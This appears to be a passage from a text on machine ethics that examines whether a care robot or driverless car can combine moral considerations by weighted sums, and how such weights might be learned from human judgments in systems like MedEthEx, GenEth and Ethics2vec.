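Every total is the same as before, but killing no longer has a term of its own. Its "separate contribution" is 12 or 0, depending on which motive the designer starts from. The difference killing makes in a particular situation doesn't depend on this choice, and a machine needs only that difference to decide what to do. But the designer can't measure the weight of killing in one kind of case and assume it holds in another.

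Interactions also increase the number of judgments that people must supply. Four yes-or-no factors need four weights in a plain sum, but 15 if every combination can have its own term. Ten factors need up to 1,023. *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* gives conditions for several formulas between these extremes, some with interaction terms for problems that a sum can't represent.

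### When a sum is valid

Multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with options judged in several respects, specifies when a sum can be used. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes the condition as a requirement that trade-offs among any subset of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose two actions have the same scores on some moral dimensions and differ on the rest. If the shared scores change by the same amounts for both actions, the actions' order must stay the same. If at least three dimensions matter, the condition holds for every subset of them, and the range of scores meets some technical assumptions, an additive function can represent the ranking.

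The ranking in the table fails this test. Without malice, letting two people die is slightly better than killing one, but with malice, killing one is better. Because both acts in each comparison have the same motive, no sum can reproduce this reversal, whatever numbers the designer gives to deaths, killing and malice.

Kagan also asks why we should add factors rather than, for example, multiply them. The choice of operation matters less than his cases do, because if an action's value is the product of several positive numbers, adding their logarithms ranks the actions in the same order. This doesn't work if a factor is zero, since the product is then zero however good the other factors are. A designer could therefore use multiplication so that a score of zero on one dimension rules out an action.

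Adding up scores requires a stricter condition when a machine faces risk. Peter Fishburn stated one that requires indifference between particular pairs of gambles. Suppose one action has an even chance of scoring 10 on both "others" and "norms" or 0 on both. A second action will score 10 on one and 0 on the other, with an even chance of either result. With weights of 0.4 for others and 0.3 for norms, both actions have an expected total of 3.5. A designer who prefers the second action because it never scores 0 on both dimensions can't use a sum of expected scores, even if she accepts adding scores when outcomes are certain.

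### Choosing different factors

When a sum fails, its defenders can say that the designer has scored the wrong things. On a view often attributed to Kant, happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, so its contribution varies. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, replies that this view involves a further value, people getting what they deserve. If desert is scored separately, happiness need not switch from good to bad. He makes the same point about music and cycling, which he enjoys separately but dislikes together, because he also cares about being able to concentrate and the combination prevents it.

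Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value, so if the contributions don't add up to the overall value, we should revise our list of what ultimately matters. This is good practice for a designer, who may discover a missing dimension by doing it. But it makes additivity almost impossible to refute. Schwarz accepts that, as a last resort, one could give each complete situation its own value, which would leave no separate contributions to add.

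Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that additivity, properly defined, hardly restricts how we value whole situations. On this view, Kagan's opponents go wrong by adding parts that overlap. Brown avoids double counting by dividing a situation into the possibilities it rules out. The following invented numbers fit the view attributed to Kant.

| Situation | Value of the situation | Value of ruling it out |
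|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 10 | −9 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 | −1 |
| Vicious and happy | −6 | 7 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −3 | 4 |

If someone is virtuous and happy, the other three situations are ruled out. Ruling them out contributes −1, 7 and 4, which add up to 10. The same calculation gives the right value for every row. The values are therefore additive, even though happiness makes the virtuous person's situation better and the vicious person's worse.

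This answers the claim that additivity conflicts with such views, but it helps little in building a machine. There are as many parts as situations, and hardly anyone has an opinion about the value of someone not being both virtuous and happy, apart from their opinions about the situations themselves. Adding up scores saves work only when there are a few dimensions that can be scored separately.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling gives a case that no fixed weights can represent. A bomb explodes if exactly one of two switches is flipped, and two villains are each trying to reach a different switch. People should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do. Give each villain a factor of 1 if he gets through and −1 if he doesn't. For a negative weighted sum to recommend calm both when the two villains get through and when neither does, the weights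 must satisfy w₁ + w₂ < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

Keeling accepts as a good reply that the real reason to panic is the explosion. A care robot could face the same pattern with two painkillers that each help alone but are poisonous together. It should score the predicted effect on the patient rather than each drug separately.

Keeling's main argument uses simpler cases. A witness should confirm an accusation only if doing so is both honest and just. Someone who has promised to give to the homeless should give if it would keep the promise, if it would be kind, or both. Suppose the two reasons in each case have equal weight, and an absent reason counts against acting as much as a present one counts in favour. The sum is then zero when only one reason is present. The model gets the testimony wrong if zero is enough for acting, and the gift wrong if it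 isn't. Unequal weights don't help, because one reason would then be enough on its own and the other wouldn't.

This is less of a problem for a machine that compares alternatives. If a reason adds 1 point when present and nothing when absent, and the risks of speaking subtract 1.5, the witness needs both reasons. If the drawbacks of giving money subtract only 0.5, either reason is enough. Keeling rejects a constant that simply favours or disfavours an act, and the proof assumes that all other considerations are balanced. A machine's alternatives usually have drawbacks of their own, so its designer doesn't have to invent such a constant.

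### Neither better, worse nor equal

A weighted sum gives every action a number, so for any two actions, either they tie or one ranks higher. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, cite Joseph Raz among the philosophers who think that having several values can make rankings incomplete. In an incomplete ranking, there are some pairs of options where neither is at least as good as the other.

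The small-improvement argument supports this. In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) uses a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. Suppose someone who knows both careers well thinks neither is better. If they were equally good, raising the accountant's salary by £100 a year would make accounting the better choice, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. But a £100 raise would hardly make accounting the better choice, so the original careers don't seem to be equally good either.

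One explanation is that one career is better but the person can't tell which. A care robot often lacks relevant facts too, such as whether its patient has broken her hip, which an X-ray would show. The argument is harder to dismiss if the difficulty remains after all the relevant facts are known.

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang rejects ignorance as an explanation and argues that such options are "on a par", which she proposes as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her chaining argument is meant to show that the options can be compared. Suppose we start with an accounting job so badly paid that skydiving is clearly better, and raise the salary in small steps until it reaches the original level. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the original pair must be comparable. This assumption about small steps is the argument's weak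 point, since similar reasoning would show that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

Vagueness is another possible explanation. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) discusses the word "healthier". Bill has strong muscles and joints but only a moderately healthy heart. Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse, and we imagine a series of versions of her, each with a healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill overall and the last is healthier, but there seems to be no exact point at which she becomes healthier than him. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. They are sympathetic to the view that one person must be at least as healthy as the other, even when it is indeterminate which one.

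A range of weights can reproduce these patterns. Suppose the care robot's designer considers any weight from 0.5 to 0.6 for others reasonable, with the weight for norms falling from 0.2 to 0.1 and the remaining weights unchanged. The original scores then give the following totals. The "short call" is an improved version of calling, which drains no battery and so raises the actor's score from −1 to 0.

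| Action | Total with weight 0.5 for others | Total with weight 0.6 for others |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Short call | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Stay and watch | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Obey and go to recharge | −1.2 | −2.1 |

Calling is better than staying at one end of the range of reasonable weights and worse at the other. The short call is better than the ordinary call at every weight in the range, but it still isn't better than staying at every weight. If the robot ranks one action above another only when it is better at every reasonable weight, calling and staying have no definite order, even when the call is short. The ranking is still useful because it rules out leaving the patient alone.

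We can't tell from the numbers whether calling and staying are incomparable, on a par, or in an indeterminate order. For many choices, this doesn't affect what the robot should do. Whether the uncertainty comes from missing facts matters more, because if it does, the robot has a reason to look for them.

With a partial ranking, a robot that can switch options may end up with one that is definitely worse than an option it gave up. It might begin with the short call, switch to staying because neither is definitely better, and then switch to the ordinary call for the same reason. Each switch seemed permissible, but the robot has drained its battery for nothing. To prevent this, it should remember the options it gave up and avoid choosing anything definitely worse than one of them.

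### Moral dimensions as voters

A designer who can't measure how much better one action is might still rank the actions on each dimension. The robot then has to combine the rankings, much as an election combines the rankings of voters. Hedden and Nebel apply this comparison to many concepts, including democracy and biodiversity, with each dimension in the place of a voter. Such rankings are ordinal, which means that they contain an order but no distances. Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least three actions, no rule for combining ordinal rankings can meet all of these conditions:

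- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every dimension ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two actions depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
- The overall ranking compares every pair of actions and contains no cycles.
- No single dimension always gets its way, whatever the others favour.

Majority rule shows how the trouble arises. Suppose the robot ranks three actions as follows.

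| Dimension | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Call | Stay | Leave |
| Norms | Stay | Leave | Call |
| Experience | Leave | Call | Stay |

Two dimensions favour calling over staying, two favour staying over leaving, and two favour leaving over calling, so the majorities form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this problem in 1785.

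Other rules have a problem because they can compare two actions only by which dimensions favour each one. Suppose the dimensions are norms, experience and others, and that norms and experience together prevail whenever they agree against others. Let the ranking from best to worst be A, B, C on norms, B, C, A on experience, and C, A, B on others. Norms and experience both favour B over C, so B must rank above C overall. If A is at least as good as B overall, then A must also rank above C, although only norms favours A over C. If B ranks above A, then experience has prevailed over both other dimensions.

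Either way, one dimension decides the ranking of some pair of actions even when the other two oppose it. A longer argument extends this to every pair, which makes that dimension a dictator. If norms and experience don't always decide the ranking when they agree, a similar argument shows that another group of dimensions, or another single dimension, does.

The argument works only if the rule compares A with B. A robot could avoid the impossibility by ranking one action above another only when it scores higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. But with the care robot's original scores, this rule leaves calling, staying and obeying unranked, because each scores higher than each of the others on some dimension.

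Numerical scores provide another way out. Suppose the rankings in the table come from these scores, and all three dimensions have equal weight.

| Action | Others | Norms | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Stay | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Leave | −8 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The sum ranks staying first, calling second and leaving last. The ranking has no cycle because each action has one total. The order of two actions depends only on their own scores, and no single dimension always determines the ranking. Unlike the rankings, the scores show that calling is only one point better for others than staying, but five points worse on norms.

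Adding the scores is justified only if a point on one moral dimension has a definite worth in points on another. Hedden and Nebel distinguish ordinal scales from interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, on which differences can be compared but the unit and zero point are arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero point is meaningful. If each moral dimension had an arbitrary unit unrelated to the others, a designer could multiply the scores for experience by 20 without changing their meaning. Leaving would then score highest, with 34 points to 24 for calling and 8 for staying. The dimensions don't need a common zero point here, because all the actions share the same weights.

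Moral dimensions may also have different types of scale. Days of pain have a natural unit and zero, whereas it may only be possible to rank broken norms by seriousness, from frowned upon to forbidden. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that plausible conditions on combining different types of scale can't all be met. Reducing every score to a rank loses information about pain. Turning ranks into numbers, as the Borda count does, adds distances between the ranks that may be meaningless.

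Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement and of what can be combined. Their reply allows for overall comparisons but doesn't defend a particular way of making them, so a designer still has to justify the numbers.

Another problem arises when several people rank the actions on each dimension. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* assumes that people's preferences within each dimension are single-peaked, a pattern that usually prevents cycles. Even then, any procedure that satisfies conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant. Such a procedure could order the dimensions lexicographically, but a designer could not use it to balance norms against welfare.

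### Comparing harm with a broken norm

One way to justify a common unit is to ask people about trade-offs. Suppose the patient, while she is well, says that she would accept three days of moderate pain to stop the robot from revealing a secret, and one day to spare her daughter a sleepless night. If these answers reflect a common unit, she should regard one revealed secret as equal to about three sleepless nights. If she says it equals ten, her answers don't support exact weights. The designer should also ask whether she would still accept three days if other things changed, such as the seriousness of her fall. If her answer changes, the independence condition fails and a plain sum misrepresents her judgments.

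On this approach, the numbers only record a comparison someone has already made. Consistent answers show which trades that person would accept, but not whether the trades are right. The patient may choose three days of pain to protect her secret, but that doesn't entitle her to impose three days of pain on her daughter.

A designer could instead look at what the norm is for. Confidentiality protects people's control over their lives and their willingness to ask for help, and the loss of either can be compared with pain. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong apart from its effects will find this approach incomplete. The designer must also avoid scoring the same loss under both the "others" and "norms" dimensions.

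Even that person can usually make some comparisons. It is right to break a trivial promise to save a life, and wrong to reveal a painful secret to spare someone a minute's boredom. Clear cases like these rule out extreme exchange rates but leave a range of possible weights. The robot can then reject an action if a single alternative scores better throughout that range.

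## Learning scores and weights from human judgments

Clear cases leave a range of possible weights, but a designer can narrow it by collecting verdicts on many cases. So far the care robot has used scores and weights to decide what to do. In this inverse problem, people say what the robot should do, and a program looks for scores and weights that lead to the same choices.

Suppose a designer considers only effects on others, with weight w₁, and norms, with weight w₂. People say that the robot should stay with its patient rather than call an ambulance. With the original scores, this verdict requires

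3w₁ + 2w₂ > 6w₁ − 5w₂

which means that w₁ is less than 2⅓ times w₂. People also say that the robot should enter the lodger's room to fetch an inhaler for a visitor who is having an asthma attack. If this scores 4 for others and −3 for norms, compared with zero for refusing, then 4w₁ > 3w₂, so w₁ is more than 0.75 times w₂. Each further verdict may narrow the range, or show that no weights fit all the verdicts.

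### A patient refuses treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen worked on this problem soon after they built Jeremy. Their program W.D., named after Ross, used his seven prima facie duties and drew on people's intuitions about particular cases to settle conflicts between the duties. Their next program, MedEthEx, handled a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health-care worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It used three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good.

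MedEthEx gives each action a level for each duty, a whole number from −2 to 2 that shows how far the action violates or satisfies that duty. To compare two actions, it subtracts the levels of one from those of the other. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear. Her decision is not fully autonomous, and she risks moderate harm and a moderate loss of benefit. The levels below are invented.

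| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do good | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The program learned that the worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. With the scores used here, the difference for autonomy must be at least −2, and either the difference for harm must be at least 1 or the difference for benefit at least 3. The patient who fears antibiotics meets the conditions for autonomy and harm, so the worker should try again. If she had refused calmly and with full understanding, accepting would score 2 for autonomy and the difference would be −3, so the worker should accept.

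MedEthEx found the rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It started with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, then refined that hypothesis until it covered all the correct preferences and none of the incorrect ones. The designers had produced the incorrect preferences by swapping the two actions in the correct ones. The program learned from four of the 18 possible cases of this kind of dilemma, and its rule gave the right answer in the other 14.

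Four well-chosen cases can settle all 18 if more harm or more lost benefit never weakens the reason for trying again, so the generalisation is less impressive than it sounds. A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and harm and lost benefit are each absent, moderate or severe. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when both are severe, the same holds for the other eight fully autonomous refusals. If moderate harm alone justifies trying again when a refusal is not fully autonomous, so does every combination that includes harm, which settles six more cases. The last three involve no harm, and verdicts on severe and moderate loss of benefit settle them. The result depends mostly on the duties and levels that the designers chose. The designers also took the right answers from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers.

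No weighted sum of the levels in the table could have replaced the rule. Moderate harm alone justifies trying again when a refusal is not fully autonomous, so twice the weight of harm must exceed twice the weight of autonomy. But severe harm doesn't justify it when a refusal is fully autonomous, so four times the weight of harm must be less than three times the weight of autonomy. No positive weights meet both conditions. If the designer instead sets the differences for autonomy at −1 and −4, weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.6 for harm and 0.3 for benefit reproduce all 18 verdicts. Whether a weighted sum fits people's judgments can therefore depend on how the designer turned the facts into levels.

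The same designers used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm a missed dose could cause, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take. As time passes, EthEl raises the levels for harm and lost benefit, and it reminds the patient or notifies a supervisor once the rule favours doing so. This design treats notifying a supervisor as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient. The care robot's patient would probably disagree, because calling someone else would reveal the secret that another conversation with her would keep.

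### Searching for the weights of reasons

Anderson and Anderson later extended the method to other fields with GenEth. Experts list the ethically relevant features of a field and judge some dilemmas, and the program derives a principle from their judgments. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) point out that GenEth can learn only from consistent judgments, so somebody has to remove contradictions first. GenEth also treats every relevant feature as the same kind of thing, whereas philosophers distinguish reasons from the circumstances that affect them.

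Their own design keeps this distinction. Each reason has a weight, which amplifiers can raise, attenuators can lower and undercutters can remove, much like Dancy's intensifiers, attenuators and disablers. For each option, the program adds up the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it. It then permits the option or options with the highest total.

In their example, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, but his niece is hungry. The promise and his own pleasure are each reasons of weight 2 to eat it, for a total of 4. His niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, but she stole a toy earlier that day, which is a reason of weight 3 not to. Giving her the cake therefore totals 2, so he should eat it. Then his mother releases him from the promise, which removes that reason. His niece also sincerely regrets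 the theft, an attenuator of weight 2 that reduces the weight of the reason against giving her the cake from 3 to 1. Eating it now totals 2 and giving it to her totals 4, so he should give it to her.

Alcaraz and colleagues assume that experts have already identified the reasons and modifiers and drawn the connections between them. Only the weights are missing, and a genetic algorithm looks for them:

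1. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights, in which every weight is 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. It counts how many training cases each list gets right. A case counts only if the list permits exactly the right options.
3. It keeps the better lists and replaces some of the others with new ones, each made from the first part of one list and the second part of another.
4. It changes one randomly chosen weight in a list to a random value.
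5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations.

For the test, the researchers generated random networks of reasons with known weights, derived 500 cases with five options each, and hid the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the other 300. The researchers compared four formulas for the effect of modifiers and checked how well each did when every weight was 2.5. The results with 50 reasons and modifiers were as follows.

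| Formula for modifiers | Correct with equal weights | Correct with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% |
| First mixed formula | 72.6% | 94.7% |
| Second mixed formula | 72.5% | 94.6% |

Learning the weights thus added between 22 and 28 percentage points, somewhat less than the 30 to 40 that Alcaraz and colleagues mention. Most of the performance came from knowing which facts count for and against which options, and in practice people would have to supply that knowledge.

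Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training case had a 40% chance of getting a random verdict instead of the correct one. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is suitable for real data, which is too optimistic because random errors largely cancel out, while people often err in the same direction. If every expert gives too little weight to the wishes of confused patients, more cases will only make the program more confident in the same mistake. All the verdicts in these experiments also came from the kind of model the algorithm was fitting, so the results show that it can recover weights when they exist, but not that human judgments have this structure.

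### Character, deeds and consequences

Experiments on the Agent-Deed-Consequence model test how people combine moral considerations. Dubljević and colleagues wrote two short stories in which the person's character, the deed and the consequences could each be good or bad, which gives eight versions of each story. In one, a doctor tells a man that he may have syphilis. The man has been faithful or unfaithful to his wife, he tells her the truth or lies, and he turns out to be healthy or she falls ill. In the other, a martial arts instructor on a hijacked plane wants to protect either the passengers or some stolen jewels. He calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone on board survives or dies.

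In the first experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each rated one version of each story, so they could not compare versions. Ratings of moral acceptability ran from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points a rating rose when one part of the story changed from bad to good.

| Part of the story | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking |
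|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequences | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

The deed mattered most in the syphilis story, and the consequences mattered most in the plane story. Dubljević and colleagues take this as a sign that the strength of each component depends on context. But each number is a weight multiplied by the difference between a good and a bad score. The death of everyone on a plane is a much worse outcome than an illness that doctors can cure, so the higher number for consequences in the plane story could reflect a higher weight, a larger difference in scores, or both. The two ways of encoding the patient's head injury have the same ambiguity. The stories also differ in more than their stakes, since one is about lying and the other about violence.

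The effect of each part depended on the others. When the consequences in the syphilis story were bad, a good character raised the rating by about 1.1 points if the man lied and 2.3 if he told the truth. Yet a plain sum predicted individual ratings nearly as well as a formula with every interaction. In the second experiment, the sum accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings of the syphilis story, compared with 51% for the fuller formula. For the hijacking story, the figures were 34% and 35%. A designer who only wants to predict such ratings loses little accuracy by using a plain sum, but may still get particular combinations wrong.

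*Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a later test of the model, gives a stronger reason for doubt. In that test, neither character nor consequences appeared to affect moral judgment when the deed was bad. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce this pattern, which resembles a rule that first excludes bad deeds and only then weighs the rest.

### The same story on paper and on screen

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, applied the model to ordinary driving. In one story, either a caring or an abusive parent is rushing a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds through, and they either arrive on time or have a minor collision. About half of the 457 participants, all professional ethicists, read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table again shows the change in points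 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Change in the story | Written version | Video version |
|---|---|---|
| Good instead of bad character | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| Obeying instead of breaking a traffic rule | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Readers judged rule-breaking more acceptable than obedience, and viewers judged the reverse. These effects partly cancelled out, so the average over both groups was only 0.14 points even though the ethicists did take traffic rules into account. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation. They suggest readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but note that an earlier study with the same written stories did not find that readers favored rule-breaking. They also think the video scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog may have drawn attention away from the collisions.

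In a second study, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Good character raised ratings of personal acceptability by 3.27 points, obeying the rules by 0.88 and avoiding a collision by 0.73. Character had the largest effect here too, though it was portrayed in a deliberately extreme way. Giving a driverless car a high weight for "character" on this evidence would be rash, especially as the participants were judging human drivers.

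The reversal is the most troubling result for someone who wants to learn weights from verdicts. A program trained on the written versions would learn that breaking traffic rules counts slightly in favour of an action, and one trained on the videos would learn that collisions hardly matter. A car should not follow either lesson, even though both programs would fit their data.

Language models can supply scores without asking people about each new case, as ArmoRM does for chatbots' answers. But a model that has learned from judgments of written scenarios may also pick up patterns peculiar to writing. A designer should therefore compare the model's scores on each dimension with people's scores, as well as comparing final verdicts. In the care robot's original sum, for example, scoring a call 3 points too high for others and 4 points too low on norms changes the total by 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.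 The total would look right although both scores were wrong, and the error would appear only when the weights changed.

### Whose weights?

Moral judgments also differ from person to person. In the hijacking story, participants who cared more about consequences in general reacted more strongly to whether the passengers survived. Cecchini and colleagues looked for similar differences between ethicists with different theoretical preferences and found none. They think this may be because everyday driving rarely brings moral theories into conflict.

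The best-known collection of verdicts is the Moral Machine experiment, an online study of unavoidable crashes that gathered millions of responses from around the world. Respondents tended to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Fitting one set of weights to everybody would hide any disagreement, while fitting a separate set to each person would be unreliable for someone who answered only a few questions. A hierarchical model estimates both levels together and moves each person's weights towards the group's when there is little data. A simple version is

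Personal weight = (n × own estimate + m × group average) / (n + m)

where *n* is the number of answers the person gave and *m* sets how strongly the group counts. Suppose the group's weight for saving more lives is 0.6, one respondent's answers suggest 0.9, and *m* is 15. After five answers, the model gives her a weight of about 0.68, and after 60 answers, 0.84.

This improves the estimates but doesn't determine whose weights a machine should use. A driverless car could follow its owner's weights, the group's or those of the people it might hit. The people outside the car have at least as much at stake as the owner, so using the owner's weights would be hard to justify, even if the model estimated them accurately.

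### Weights behind a machine's behaviour

The inverse problem also arises when a machine is already in use and nobody outside the company knows what it weighs. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, starts from the assumption that the machine's behaviour is optimal for some set of losses. The simplest case is a machine that calculates how likely danger is and acts when the result passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms. If the machine's threshold minimises its average loss, a small change in either direction must bring no gain. This gives

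Loss from a false alarm / loss from a missed danger = slope × (share of dangerous cases / share of safe cases)

The slope is how much the share of dangers caught rises when the threshold falls slightly, divided by how much the share of safe cases that cause false alarms rises.

Suppose a quarter of falls cause an injury, and lowering the care robot's threshold a little would catch another 2% of injuries and cause false alarms in another 10% of harmless falls. The slope is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 1/15. By this reasoning, the robot treats a missed injury as 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The patient's family can discuss whether that is reasonable without seeing the program, but they need records of what happened after each fall, including those for which the robot called nobody.

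Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated machines with different loss ratios and reconstructed the ratios from their decisions. He then extended it to machines that choose from a continuous range, such as a car choosing its speed. Driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of arriving late. At the optimal speed, the two effects, multiplied by their weights, cancel out. In a simulation of ten driving styles on a 250-kilometre trip, the aggressive styles implied a higher weight for arriving on time.

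Over a whole trip, the effects must sum to zero, so the ratio of the weights is minus the total change in the risk of lateness divided by the total change in the risk of an accident. The printed formula divides the two changes at each moment and adds the results. If the correct ratio were 2 at each of four moments, the formula would give 8 instead of 2.

With more than two risks, the method leaves some of the ratios between weights undetermined. Four weights have three independent ratios, and one equation can fix only one of them. The result also depends on the machine being competent. A care robot that misses injuries because its camera is dirty may appear to give them little weight.

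Bontempi also concludes that if a car trained on empty roads in Arizona drives the same way in crowded Naples, an Italian driver who accepts its style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers did. This is doubtful as a claim about her values, because she may not know the risk or may have no other car. It makes more sense as a warning about what her acceptance would imply if she were fully informed.

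### Weights that fit equally well

Only the ratios between weights affect a choice, so those ratios are the most that can be learned from verdicts about what to do, and even they can remain uncertain. In the version of the refusal cases that a weighted sum could fit, the weights were 1 for autonomy, 0.6 for harm and 0.3 for benefit. Weights of 1, 0.55 and 0.4 reproduce the same 18 verdicts, so the verdicts cannot settle a new case in which the two sets disagree. They disagree, for example, when a refusal is not fully autonomous, no harm threatens, and the loss of benefit lies between moderate and severe, with a difference of 3. The first set gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the worker should accept the refusal. The second gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the worker should try again.

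The uncertainty becomes much worse if the weights can differ in every situation. Whenever each of two actions is better than the other on some dimension, some positive weights favour the first and others favour the second. A designer could therefore match people's verdicts on 100 such dilemmas by choosing new weights for each, and still be unable to predict the next verdict. To make predictions, the designer has to specify in advance how the weights depend on facts such as urgency, and use the same formula for every case.

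Testing the formula on situations left out of its training data can then show whether it captures a general pattern or only reproduces the verdicts it was trained on. The new situations should differ in kind from the old ones. MedEthEx and the genetic algorithm were both tested on new combinations of familiar facts, which is easier than handling a new kind of dilemma.

The two stories from Dubljević and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose a program learns three fixed weights from the syphilis story in the second experiment and uses them to rank the eight versions of the hijacking. It orders 22 of the 28 pairs (79%) correctly, judged by the ranking from the hijacking's own fitted sum. But in 19 of the pairs, one version is at least as good in every respect, so any positive weights would order them correctly. The program gets only three of the other nine pairs right, where the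 considerations conflict. For example, it ranks a well-meaning man who calms the hijacker while everyone dies above a greedy man who cripples him while everyone survives, but the participants' ratings imply the opposite order. A test of learned weights should therefore report accuracy separately for cases in which the considerations conflict.

Passing such a test would still only show that a program can predict people's judgments. Suppose carers routinely override elderly patients who refuse treatment, and a program learns to predict which refusals they will override. Successful predictions for new patients would show that the carers are consistent, but not that they are right. Someone would still have to ask whether the learned pattern is justified, and the patients should have a say. This is easier with a rule like the one MedEthEx learned, because a patient can object to a specific clause,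 for example by asking why any harm at all should be enough to reopen a decision she has already made.
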